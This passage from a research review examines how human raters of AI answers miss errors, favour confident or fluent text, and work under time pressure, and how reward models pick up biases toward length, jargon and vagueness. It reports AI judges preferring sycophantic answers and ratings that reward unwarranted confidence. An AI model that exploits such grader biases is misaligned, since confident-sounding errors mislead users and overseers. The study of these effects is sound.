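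A rater can also read a strange detail closely and still choose the answer that contains it. One participant saw two answers to a question about interesting flavourings for beef patties. The first claimed, off topic, that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and the second suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The participant spent an unusually long time on the words about the weapon, then chose the first answer. This is a single case, and perhaps the participant found the answer funny. But it shows why a record of what raters looked at can't settle whether they judge by gist, because it doesn't measure how much weight they gave each detail.

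The mouse method may change how people read. Blurring hides the headings and lists that normally help people decide where to look, and moving a pointer along each line is slow. In a pilot study, some people said the small window of clear text helped them concentrate, while others complained that it held them back. Raters with an ordinary screen might read either more or less of each answer.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

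People may not remember a text even a few seconds after reading it. Psychologists test this by letting people choose between two options, secretly giving them the one they rejected, and asking why they chose it. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They often gave confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted this test to AI answers. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset that de Langis and colleagues used. After half of the choices, on average, a new page appeared within a second. It showed a single answer, described it as the one the participant had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer "A" or "B" or show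 the other answer. The texts were 50 to 500 characters long.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Their explanations after unreported swaps were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how people came to connect Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

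The result fits the part of fuzzy-trace theory that says verbatim memory fades quickly, since people could soon forget the exact wording of the answer they picked. But according to the theory, they should still remember its gist, so they should have noticed any swap between answers with different main points. If most of the pairs differed in meaning, the result would be hard to explain with the theory.

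It's unclear whether they did. Wu required the two answers to differ in wording, measured by counting changed characters, but didn't sort the pairs by meaning, so many may have had much the same gist. The participants' choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that they often found the two answers about equally good. When two answers say roughly the same thing, people can detect the swap only from the wording, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that they would often miss it.

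The rejected answer was also familiar, because the participants had read it moments before. To object, they had to remember which of two familiar texts they had picked. That is harder than recognising that a text is new, and remembering the gist helps less with it. In the experiments on children's memory, children accepted sentences they had never heard because the meaning was familiar.

### Why so few people objected

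The participants' explanations suggest that they remembered more than the 91% figure implies. Wu classified each one by the answer whose content it described.

| Explanation after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
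| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant, for example, praised an answer for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the answer they had chosen but not of the one on the screen. Together, the 69 explanations of this kind and the 18 objections make 87 of the 200 that show some memory of the original choice, or about two thirds if the vague ones are left out. Most of these people seem to have kept at least part of the gist.

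Participants may have failed to object because they never read the page properly. Someone who has just made a choice already knows the reason and can write it down without checking the text that the page describes as theirs. The experiment didn't track what participants read, so it can't distinguish careless reading from a failure of memory.

Others may have noticed and kept quiet. Websites don't usually misreport what someone has just clicked on, so a participant who sensed something was wrong could reasonably have blamed their memory or a misclick. They also had little to gain by complaining, and a dispute might have put at risk the approval rate of at least 95% that they needed to take part. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who objected at least once, they make up 40% of the participants. Wu also cites research on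 pupil size suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it.

Participants whose explanations describe the text on the screen had not necessarily forgotten the original. The page asked them to justify that text, and they may simply have done so. Or, as Ghafouri and colleagues would suggest, they may have had no real preference to remember. The lack of a preference could also account for many of the vague explanations.

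The classifications could also contain some errors. AI models did most of them, with manual checks. Two models agreed in every case on whether someone had objected. Matching a short remark to one of two similar answers is harder, and a second review changed 13 classifications.

Wu argues that whether people notice the swap makes no difference to training, because rating platforms record only their clicks. But in ordinary rating nobody swaps the answers, and the participants had made their real choices before the swap. The 91% therefore doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, and it shouldn't be treated as if it did when reading Wu's separate experiment with deliberately reversed labels. It is more relevant to the reasons that raters write down. If people can explain a choice they didn't make as fluently as one they did, those reasons are weak evidence of how they chose. The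 problem may be smaller for professional raters, who can often see both answers while they write.

A fairer test of gist would use altered pairs like those proposed for the refund example, in which either the conclusion or only the number differs. After each choice, the experimenter would show both answers and ask which one the participant had picked. Asking directly would also remove most of the awkwardness of contradicting the website.

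### Time, pay and fatigue

Participants in these experiments each judged a modest number of mostly short answers, while professional raters may do similar work for hours under time limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the newspaper's report on people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said that after six months her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and that in those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more.

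De Langis and colleagues recorded a reading pace of about a third of a second per word, so a 500-word response would take a little under three minutes to read. Reading two such responses once would take five or six minutes. That would have left more than 24 minutes under the old limit for checking facts and writing up the ratings, but would leave less than ten under the new one. Raters would therefore mostly cut back on checking, since even a hurried rater has to do some reading.

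Some earlier time limits were shorter. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes, about enough time to read 550 words once. Their tasks included comparing an answer with its sources, and Google warned in its instructions that such answers often misrepresented the evidence or added to it.

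Hurried raters may miss errors because they lose track of details, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts, or because they have no time to look anything up. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by putting the correct facts on screen and varying only the time limit. The press accounts describe working conditions but don't measure how many errors raters miss, so the size of the effect is unknown.

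Rater pay varies widely. GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which also includes Google's reply that their ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its models. Participants in academic studies can earn less. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which is roughly $10 an hour or less at the recorded reading speed. Raters in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of written and spoken answers, earned $12 an hour, and 5 of the 53 text raters failed an attention check.

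How an employer calculates pay may matter as much as the amount. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed people creating training conversations. In-house staff earned an hourly wage, while outside workers earned a fixed sum for each conversation the company accepted and could have to redo a poor one without extra pay. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected quality. A worker paid per conversation has reason to work fast and avoid mistakes that a reviewer would notice, but little reason to spend ten minutes checking a date that the reviewer probably won't check.

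Raters' hours can be long and irregular. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. Her first project ended abruptly within days. She was then offered work evaluating chatbot conversations, starting on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and she kept going until she had to sleep. She scored, among other things, how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. She presumably read the last conversations of the night less closely than the first, though nobody measured this.

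Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several people hired to help train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. When such use goes unnoticed, a rating recorded as a human judgement may be no evidence of how people read.

Working conditions might also push ratings in a consistent direction instead of just making them noisier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If strained raters supply a share f of the ratings, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for it rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model that fits this split exactly will score the comforting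 answer about 0.12 points higher.

More ratings would not remove this shift, because the strained raters all lean the same way. Shared conditions can also make a group of raters less informative than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

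The same arithmetic would apply to fatigue if tired raters stop reading sooner and so favour answers that open well. For now, these numbers are only illustrations. Most evidence on strain among data workers comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge little direct evidence about people who rank AI answers.

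## Do confident and fluent answers get credit for accuracy they lack?

A rater short of time has to choose which claims to check, and an answer's tone may influence that choice. Suppose answer A in the refund example says "You definitely have 30 days", and another version says "I think you have 30 days". Both give the same wrong number, but the second gives the rater a reason to look it up.

People seem to notice fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident. There is less evidence that the confident tone itself makes people prefer an answer, partly because confident answers also tend to contain more information. In some experiments, people judged which answer was better. Others measured whether people believed an answer or would act on it, so they are only indirect evidence about preference raters, who often have time and instructions that ordinary users lack.

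### Varying the tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In a hidden instruction, they told the model to answer either cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. With two other instructions, they asked for short, simple words or for long, technical ones. They also collected answers written without any of these instructions, for a total of 1,500 outputs.

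Three separate groups of Prolific workers, who didn't see the hidden instructions, rated these outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The second looked for seven kinds of error, with instructions to check facts using Google or Wikipedia. The third judged how assertive and how complex each output was. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

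| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which raters found a factual error | Outputs in which Hosking and colleagues found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In answers written without a hidden instruction, raters reported factual errors about a fifth as often as Hosking and colleagues did. They reported errors more than half as often in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Raters also wrongly found the most errors in the cautious answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the fewest.

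Complex language, such as long words and technical terms, apparently had no such effect. The raters' estimates of factual errors did not change significantly with complexity, although Hosking and colleagues found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

The pattern for assertiveness also held for errors that raters could check on the page, where an answer misrepresented material in the prompt. Raters reported these errors in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of authoritative ones, while Hosking and colleagues found them in 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters could see both a news article and its summary on the screen, so a lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain why they missed these errors.

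### Objections to the comparison

The cautious instruction raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates because raters find them hard to interpret, and they report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. Still, this removes about a quarter of the cautious answers, perhaps those to the hardest prompts, so the rest may have been easier to get right.

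The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. This may be why they contained fewer errors, and it could also have made those errors easier to find. The raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and checking both for seven kinds of error. In that time a rater might be able to look up every claim in a short answer but not in a long one. Some of the effect that Hosking and colleagues attribute to tone could therefore come from length.

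A more serious worry is that the researchers themselves served as the experts. They knew what they expected to find and could not be blinded to an answer's tone, so they may have searched the authoritative answers harder and found more errors there as a result. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The sample is also small, with about 60 outputs per instruction. The error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 outputs, a difference that could be due to chance.

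The main result holds even if authoritative answers don't contain more errors than cautious ones. Raters reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones. If they were right, cautious answers would have to be about three times as likely to contain an error, but Hosking and colleagues' evidence suggests, if anything, that authoritative answers contain more. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence for its direction is fairly convincing for these models and for raters working at this speed.

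### Do raters prefer a confident tone?

Raters can miss an error without preferring the answer that contains it. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so the correlation between them can't simply reflect individual raters who gave high marks for everything.

However, the correlation of 0.68 probably overstates the appeal of a confident tone. The third group was asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer is already partly a good one. Refusals may also have raised the correlation, since they sound unsure and score badly, and Hosking and colleagues mention excluding them only when calculating error rates. They accept that the correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or the reverse.

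The hidden instructions give better evidence of cause and effect, and they suggest that extra confidence helps only modestly. Authoritative answers scored only slightly higher than answers written without an instruction, while cautious ones scored worst. Some of the cautious answers deserved their low scores. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks this down may be objecting to the missing recipe rather than the timid tone.

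In an earlier part of the same study, Hosking and colleagues looked at which of ten kinds of error lowered quality scores in 900 outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. But raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, and unreliable labels would make the link between factual errors and quality scores look weaker than it is.

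This part of the study also contains fairly direct evidence of a halo effect. As an attention check, raters sometimes saw an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression, which affected their other judgements. Some raters may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

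### Bad grammar and bad advice

If raters reward fluency, they should penalise clumsy language even when the facts are right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared this penalty with the penalty for factual errors. (This Wu did not run the experiment with swapped answers.) They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but read as if someone still learning English had written them. Each version came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

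The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones were false claims and bad suggestions. For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with minor errors recommended meditation with a made-up guide and ten hours of sleep. The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each one. A group of 20 "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English, not in the topics.

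Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings using Elo, the chess rating system. Elo uses the same formula as most reward models, but scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Applying the formula to the published ratings gives an answer's expected share of wins, with a tie as half a win, which shows how much each flaw mattered. In every row below, the opponent is a correct, well-written answer of about 100 words.

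| Flaw in the other answer | Expected share for the correct answer: crowd workers | Expected share for the correct answer: experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Half the length | 67% | 68% |

The crowd workers penalised bad grammar about as much as three major factual errors, while the experts penalised the factual errors far more. As a result, the crowd rated long answers with major errors higher than short correct ones (1,025 against 970), and the experts rated them lower (892 against 1,029).

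Careless clicking can't explain the whole pattern. It would push all the crowd's figures towards 50%, but the crowd favoured the longer answer almost exactly as strongly as the experts did. The two groups differed mainly in how they responded to false content. Wu and Aji conclude that people generally don't check facts thoroughly unless an error is glaring, and even advice to drink ten cups of coffee for stress apparently wasn't glaring enough for the crowd.

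This experiment comes closer than most to separating errors of detail from errors in the main point. The crowd workers treated three minor and three major errors almost alike, which looks more like low effort than reliance on gist. Raters relying on gist should have tolerated wrong names and numbers but rejected bad advice. The experts' choices fit the theory better, since major errors hurt an answer much more than minor ones, though three minor errors also hurt it somewhat. But any careful reader would penalise serious errors more, whether or not they relied on gist.

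GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the answers differ in more than the intended flaw, and halving an answer's length removes content as well as words. The experts' ratings rest on only about 33 comparisons per kind of answer, so small differences in their column are weak evidence. The penalty for bad grammar also doesn't show that unusually elegant prose gets higher ratings, which would matter more for current models because their answers rarely contain grammatical mistakes.

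### Programmers who could run the code

Raters who can test an answer might depend less on how it reads. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. In each pair, one answer came from ChatGPT and the other was the human answer that the asker had accepted. Both had the same formatting.

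Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could search the web and run code, but not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT, and all of them tested at least part of an answer. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

Participants preferred the human answers in 65% of comparisons and rated them as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT. In the 35% where they preferred ChatGPT, its answer was wrong 77% of the time. But Kabir and colleagues had included wrong ChatGPT answers for five of the eight questions, so a person choosing among ChatGPT's answers without regard to accuracy would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The 77% comes from only about twenty choices, too few to conclude that the errors made the answers more attractive.

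When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 said the explanations had seemed logical and insightful, or the solutions thorough and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, though familiarity with a topic didn't predict who missed errors. Of the six who said language had affected their preference, four liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured writing and two liked the casual style of the human answers.

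These explanations are plausible, but people gave them after the fact, and the experiment didn't vary style separately from content. Participants could also tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some may have been reacting to the source. ChatGPT did sound more confident than the programmers, on average. In a separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that it used 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 13% more of the words that their software links with confidence and influence.

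The researchers also found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. They used the free version of the time, based on GPT-3.5, so that figure is weak evidence about current models. Checking part of an answer, even by running it, often didn't show people that the answer was wrong, and that finding is likely to last longer.

### Believing an answer

In other experiments, people judge how likely an answer is to be right instead of stating a preference. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions were correct. Each answer came with an explanation written by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

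When people read the models' usual explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities favored the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the model's answers sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether they came with a long explanation (typically about 60 to 115 words), a short one (about 24 to 34 words) or none. People's confidence in the answers rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with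 none, which is effectively the same.

Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow processing, in which people use simple cues such as length instead of working through the argument. But their participants had few other ways to judge the answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than the model's. Unlike many paid raters, those who judged trivia answers weren't allowed to look anything up.

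This experiment also asked about one answer at a time. Someone might believe a long answer more than a short one and still prefer the short one because it is quicker to read. Trusting an answer more would affect a rater's choice in a pairwise comparison only if the rater also gave accuracy a good deal of weight.

### Acting on an answer

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied reliance by asking people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves. The participants spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pairing. They saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...".

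The answer was missing, so its content, length and layout couldn't influence the decision. The experiment therefore tested confident wording alone, which is unusual because raters nearly always see the whole answer. People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

People also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Models hedge more in Japanese, as people do, but the extra hedging may not protect users from wrong answers if they read "I think" as ordinary politeness instead of a warning. The same wording could therefore affect ratings differently in different languages, although Rathi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate answers.

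Whether these figures show too much reliance depends on how often the strongly worded answers are right. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and about 15% in the other three languages, so relying on them two thirds of the time doesn't look reckless. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the error rates ranged from 38% in English to 77% in German, so the same trust would often be misplaced.

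To estimate the overall risk, the researchers multiplied the rate of reliance by the rate of error. For GPT-4o this gives 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The two rates come from different questions, and the multiplication assumes that people are just as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That assumption is reasonable when people see only the opening words, but not when they can read the whole answer and notice that it makes no sense.

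### Is confidence a fair cue?

A rater who can't check an answer may do well to consider how confident it sounds. If a model tends to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, its confident answers are more likely to be right, so preferring them is not simply a mistake.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) posed 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence, so any hedging was spontaneous. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64.0% compared with 40.2%.

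Suppose a rater has to choose between a hedged and an unhedged answer, exactly one of which is right. At these rates, the unhedged answer would be right 73% of the time if the two answers' errors were independent. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have better odds choosing the unhedged answer.

Pairs in which only one answer hedges are not typical, though. The models hedged only about one answer in six, so in roughly 70% of randomly chosen pairs, either both answers would contain a hedge or neither would. Hedging is a fair guide to accuracy in the remaining pairs, but 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedge, so it doesn't help raters spot most errors.

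Two answers to the same question also share its difficulty, so if models hedge mainly because a question is hard, hedging is a weaker sign of which answer is right. Sadi and colleagues found that wrong answers still contained more hedges after they adjusted for differences between questions and between models, so difficulty is probably not the only reason. But ranking answers by how uncertain they sound identified the wrong one in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

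The models were particularly poor at signalling when they were guessing. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it and the model answered anyway, 52% of the answers were wrong. Of those wrong answers, 27% contained a hedge, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only about 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", and nearly all the other unhedged ones were plain statements. The authoritative tone that Hosking and colleagues asked for is therefore a rather extreme case. In ordinary use, a wrong answer usually sounds as matter-of-fact as a right one. Judging tone is also somewhat subjective, and the two people who coded it in this study agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and scored it again.

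### Hedges in the right place

People should be better at judging a model's answers if it hedges when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the correct one.

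Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI model places its best guess at the one described, choosing from 24 similar pieces. In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the describer's point of view, usually without seeing the board, and decided whether to accept, question or correct each move.

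When people saw the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. When the messages also included a precise, accurate description of the piece the model had placed, people accepted 57% of wrong moves and the same share of right ones as before. The model sounded no less confident, but people could now catch errors by comparing the description with what they had asked for.

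Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew which moves were wrong. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be chance.

A real system has to hedge without being told which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were barely better than random. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but this drop was not statistically reliable. People also took hedges on right moves seriously, and their acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%.

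This study measured reliance on moves in a puzzle, and participants didn't choose between two answers, but it suggests that responding to confidence is not in itself the error. Doing so improved people's decisions when hedges were well placed and led them to reject correct work when hedges were badly placed.

A preference rater has less reason than an ordinary user to judge accuracy by how confident an answer sounds. A user mainly needs to decide whether to trust one answer. A developer pays a rater to judge quality, and a program could count hedges much more cheaply. A rater who marks an answer as accurate because it sounds sure adds no information about whether it is true. The rating may also reward unwarranted confidence, which would make confidence a worse guide to accuracy in future answers.

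## Do raters prefer vague answers to precise ones?

Detail can influence a rater much as a confident tone does. In the refund example, one reply might give the customer "a limited time" to return the headphones, another "14 days", which is correct, and a third "30 days", which is wrong. A rater who dislikes precision would choose "a limited time". A rater who doesn't check would accept "30 days" as readily as "14 days". A rater who rewards the appearance of precision would prefer "30 days" to "a limited time" because it contains a number.

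If raters disliked precision, they would train a model to give vaguer answers, whereas rewarding apparent precision would encourage it to make up details. There is little evidence that raters dislike precision, and much better evidence that they often fail to check precise details. They seem to reward some outward signs of careful work, such as lists and citations, but exact numbers and names appear to do little to raise ordinary ratings.

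### Specific answers against vague ones

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how people and reward models respond to five features of AI writing in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise might say that it supports health and enhances well-being, while a specific one might say that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

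To make each pair, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to increase one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways and this way both answers are subject to that risk. For vagueness, they told GPT-4o to make the specific version about as long as the vague one by going deeper into the most relevant point.

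For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote decided which response was preferred. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same pairs.

On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer answer in 60.1%, compared with 33.7%. They also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

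The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These results are evidence against the idea that people generally prefer vague answers. They also show that a reward model's scores don't reliably reflect what people like, even though the model was trained on preference data.

### Who judged the vague answers

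The human evidence is weaker for vagueness than for the other features because it doesn't come from ordinary raters. Workers recruited through Prolific judged the pairs that tested length, structure, jargon and sycophancy. Three members of the research team judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions were about language technology research and needed specialist knowledge.

They agreed with one another 85.7% of the time, more than the Prolific workers did on any other feature. Random choices would score about 75% on this measure, or slightly less if some people chose a tie. But these raters knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague version. Specialists may also want details that other readers wouldn't miss.

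The Prolific workers' agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, about what random choices would produce. Some of the reward models' disagreement with people on these features may therefore come from noise in the human votes.

The vague answers may also have differed from the specific ones in layout. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics and the specific one is continuous prose. When the researchers varied only structure, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, so structure may explain part of their apparent preference for vague answers.

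No pair was designed to set a correct detail against a wrong one, so the experiment tests whether people like specific claims, but not whether they would notice a false one.

### Lists in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The collection combines several preference datasets, so these figures don't describe one group of raters following one set of instructions.

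The preference for structure also appeared in the controlled pairs, where people chose the more structured answer about as often as the reward models did. This is an exception to the slight negative average across the five features. The preference may be sensible, since a list can be easier to use than a paragraph. Vagueness had no similar advantage in the training data, where its correlation with the recorded choices was about the same as its correlation with the research team's own judgements.

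Vague answers could still benefit from raters' preference for lists. If lists in the training data tend to contain vaguer claims than prose does, a reward model could learn to favour vagueness as well as the list layout, even though raters wanted only the layout.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A reply that says "a limited time" can't get the number of days wrong. But vagueness gives an answer this advantage only if raters catch errors in specific answers, and the raters that Hosking and colleagues studied missed most factual errors. The advantage might even grow as raters check more carefully, unless they also penalise answers for leaving out what the user needs.

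### Teaching a reward model to discount vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. They left the winning answer unchanged and kept it as the winner. Nobody had to rate the new pairs, because the rewritten answer had already lost before GPT-4o added the fault.

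The team used between 500 and 1,000 of these examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they added some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the training data wouldn't be entirely artificial. Further training then lowered the scores of answers with the feature.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose the answer with more of it (percentage points) | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
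|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

After the correction, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models hadn't favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so the correction made them favour both too little. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

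The correction may work less well outside this experiment. GPT-4o wrote both the extra training examples and the test pairs from the same rewriting instructions, so the reward models could have learned to recognise its particular way of being vague. The researchers also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot. Even if the correction works in general, it only teaches the model to avoid vague text, so the model could still score "30 days" as highly as "14 days" when only one of them is correct.

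### Numbers and names in ordinary ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence from ordinary raters. The researchers analysed 29,347 chatbot answers from the PRISM dataset, rated from 1 to 100 by 1,396 people. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to the same prompt that the same person had rated.

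The density of specifics in each answer was measured by counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, excluding capitalised words that start a sentence. After adjustment for length and other features, answers one standard deviation denser in specifics were rated 0.51 points lower on average. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. Density made little difference, since a person's scores for the answers to one prompt typically spanned 52 points.

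Density also had almost no relationship with how factual and informative people thought an answer was, though they thought longer answers were more factual. People who said they especially valued factuality didn't give denser answers more credit either.

In their written comments, though, people asked for detail more often than for brevity. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the study's keyword rules missed roughly four out of five such requests.

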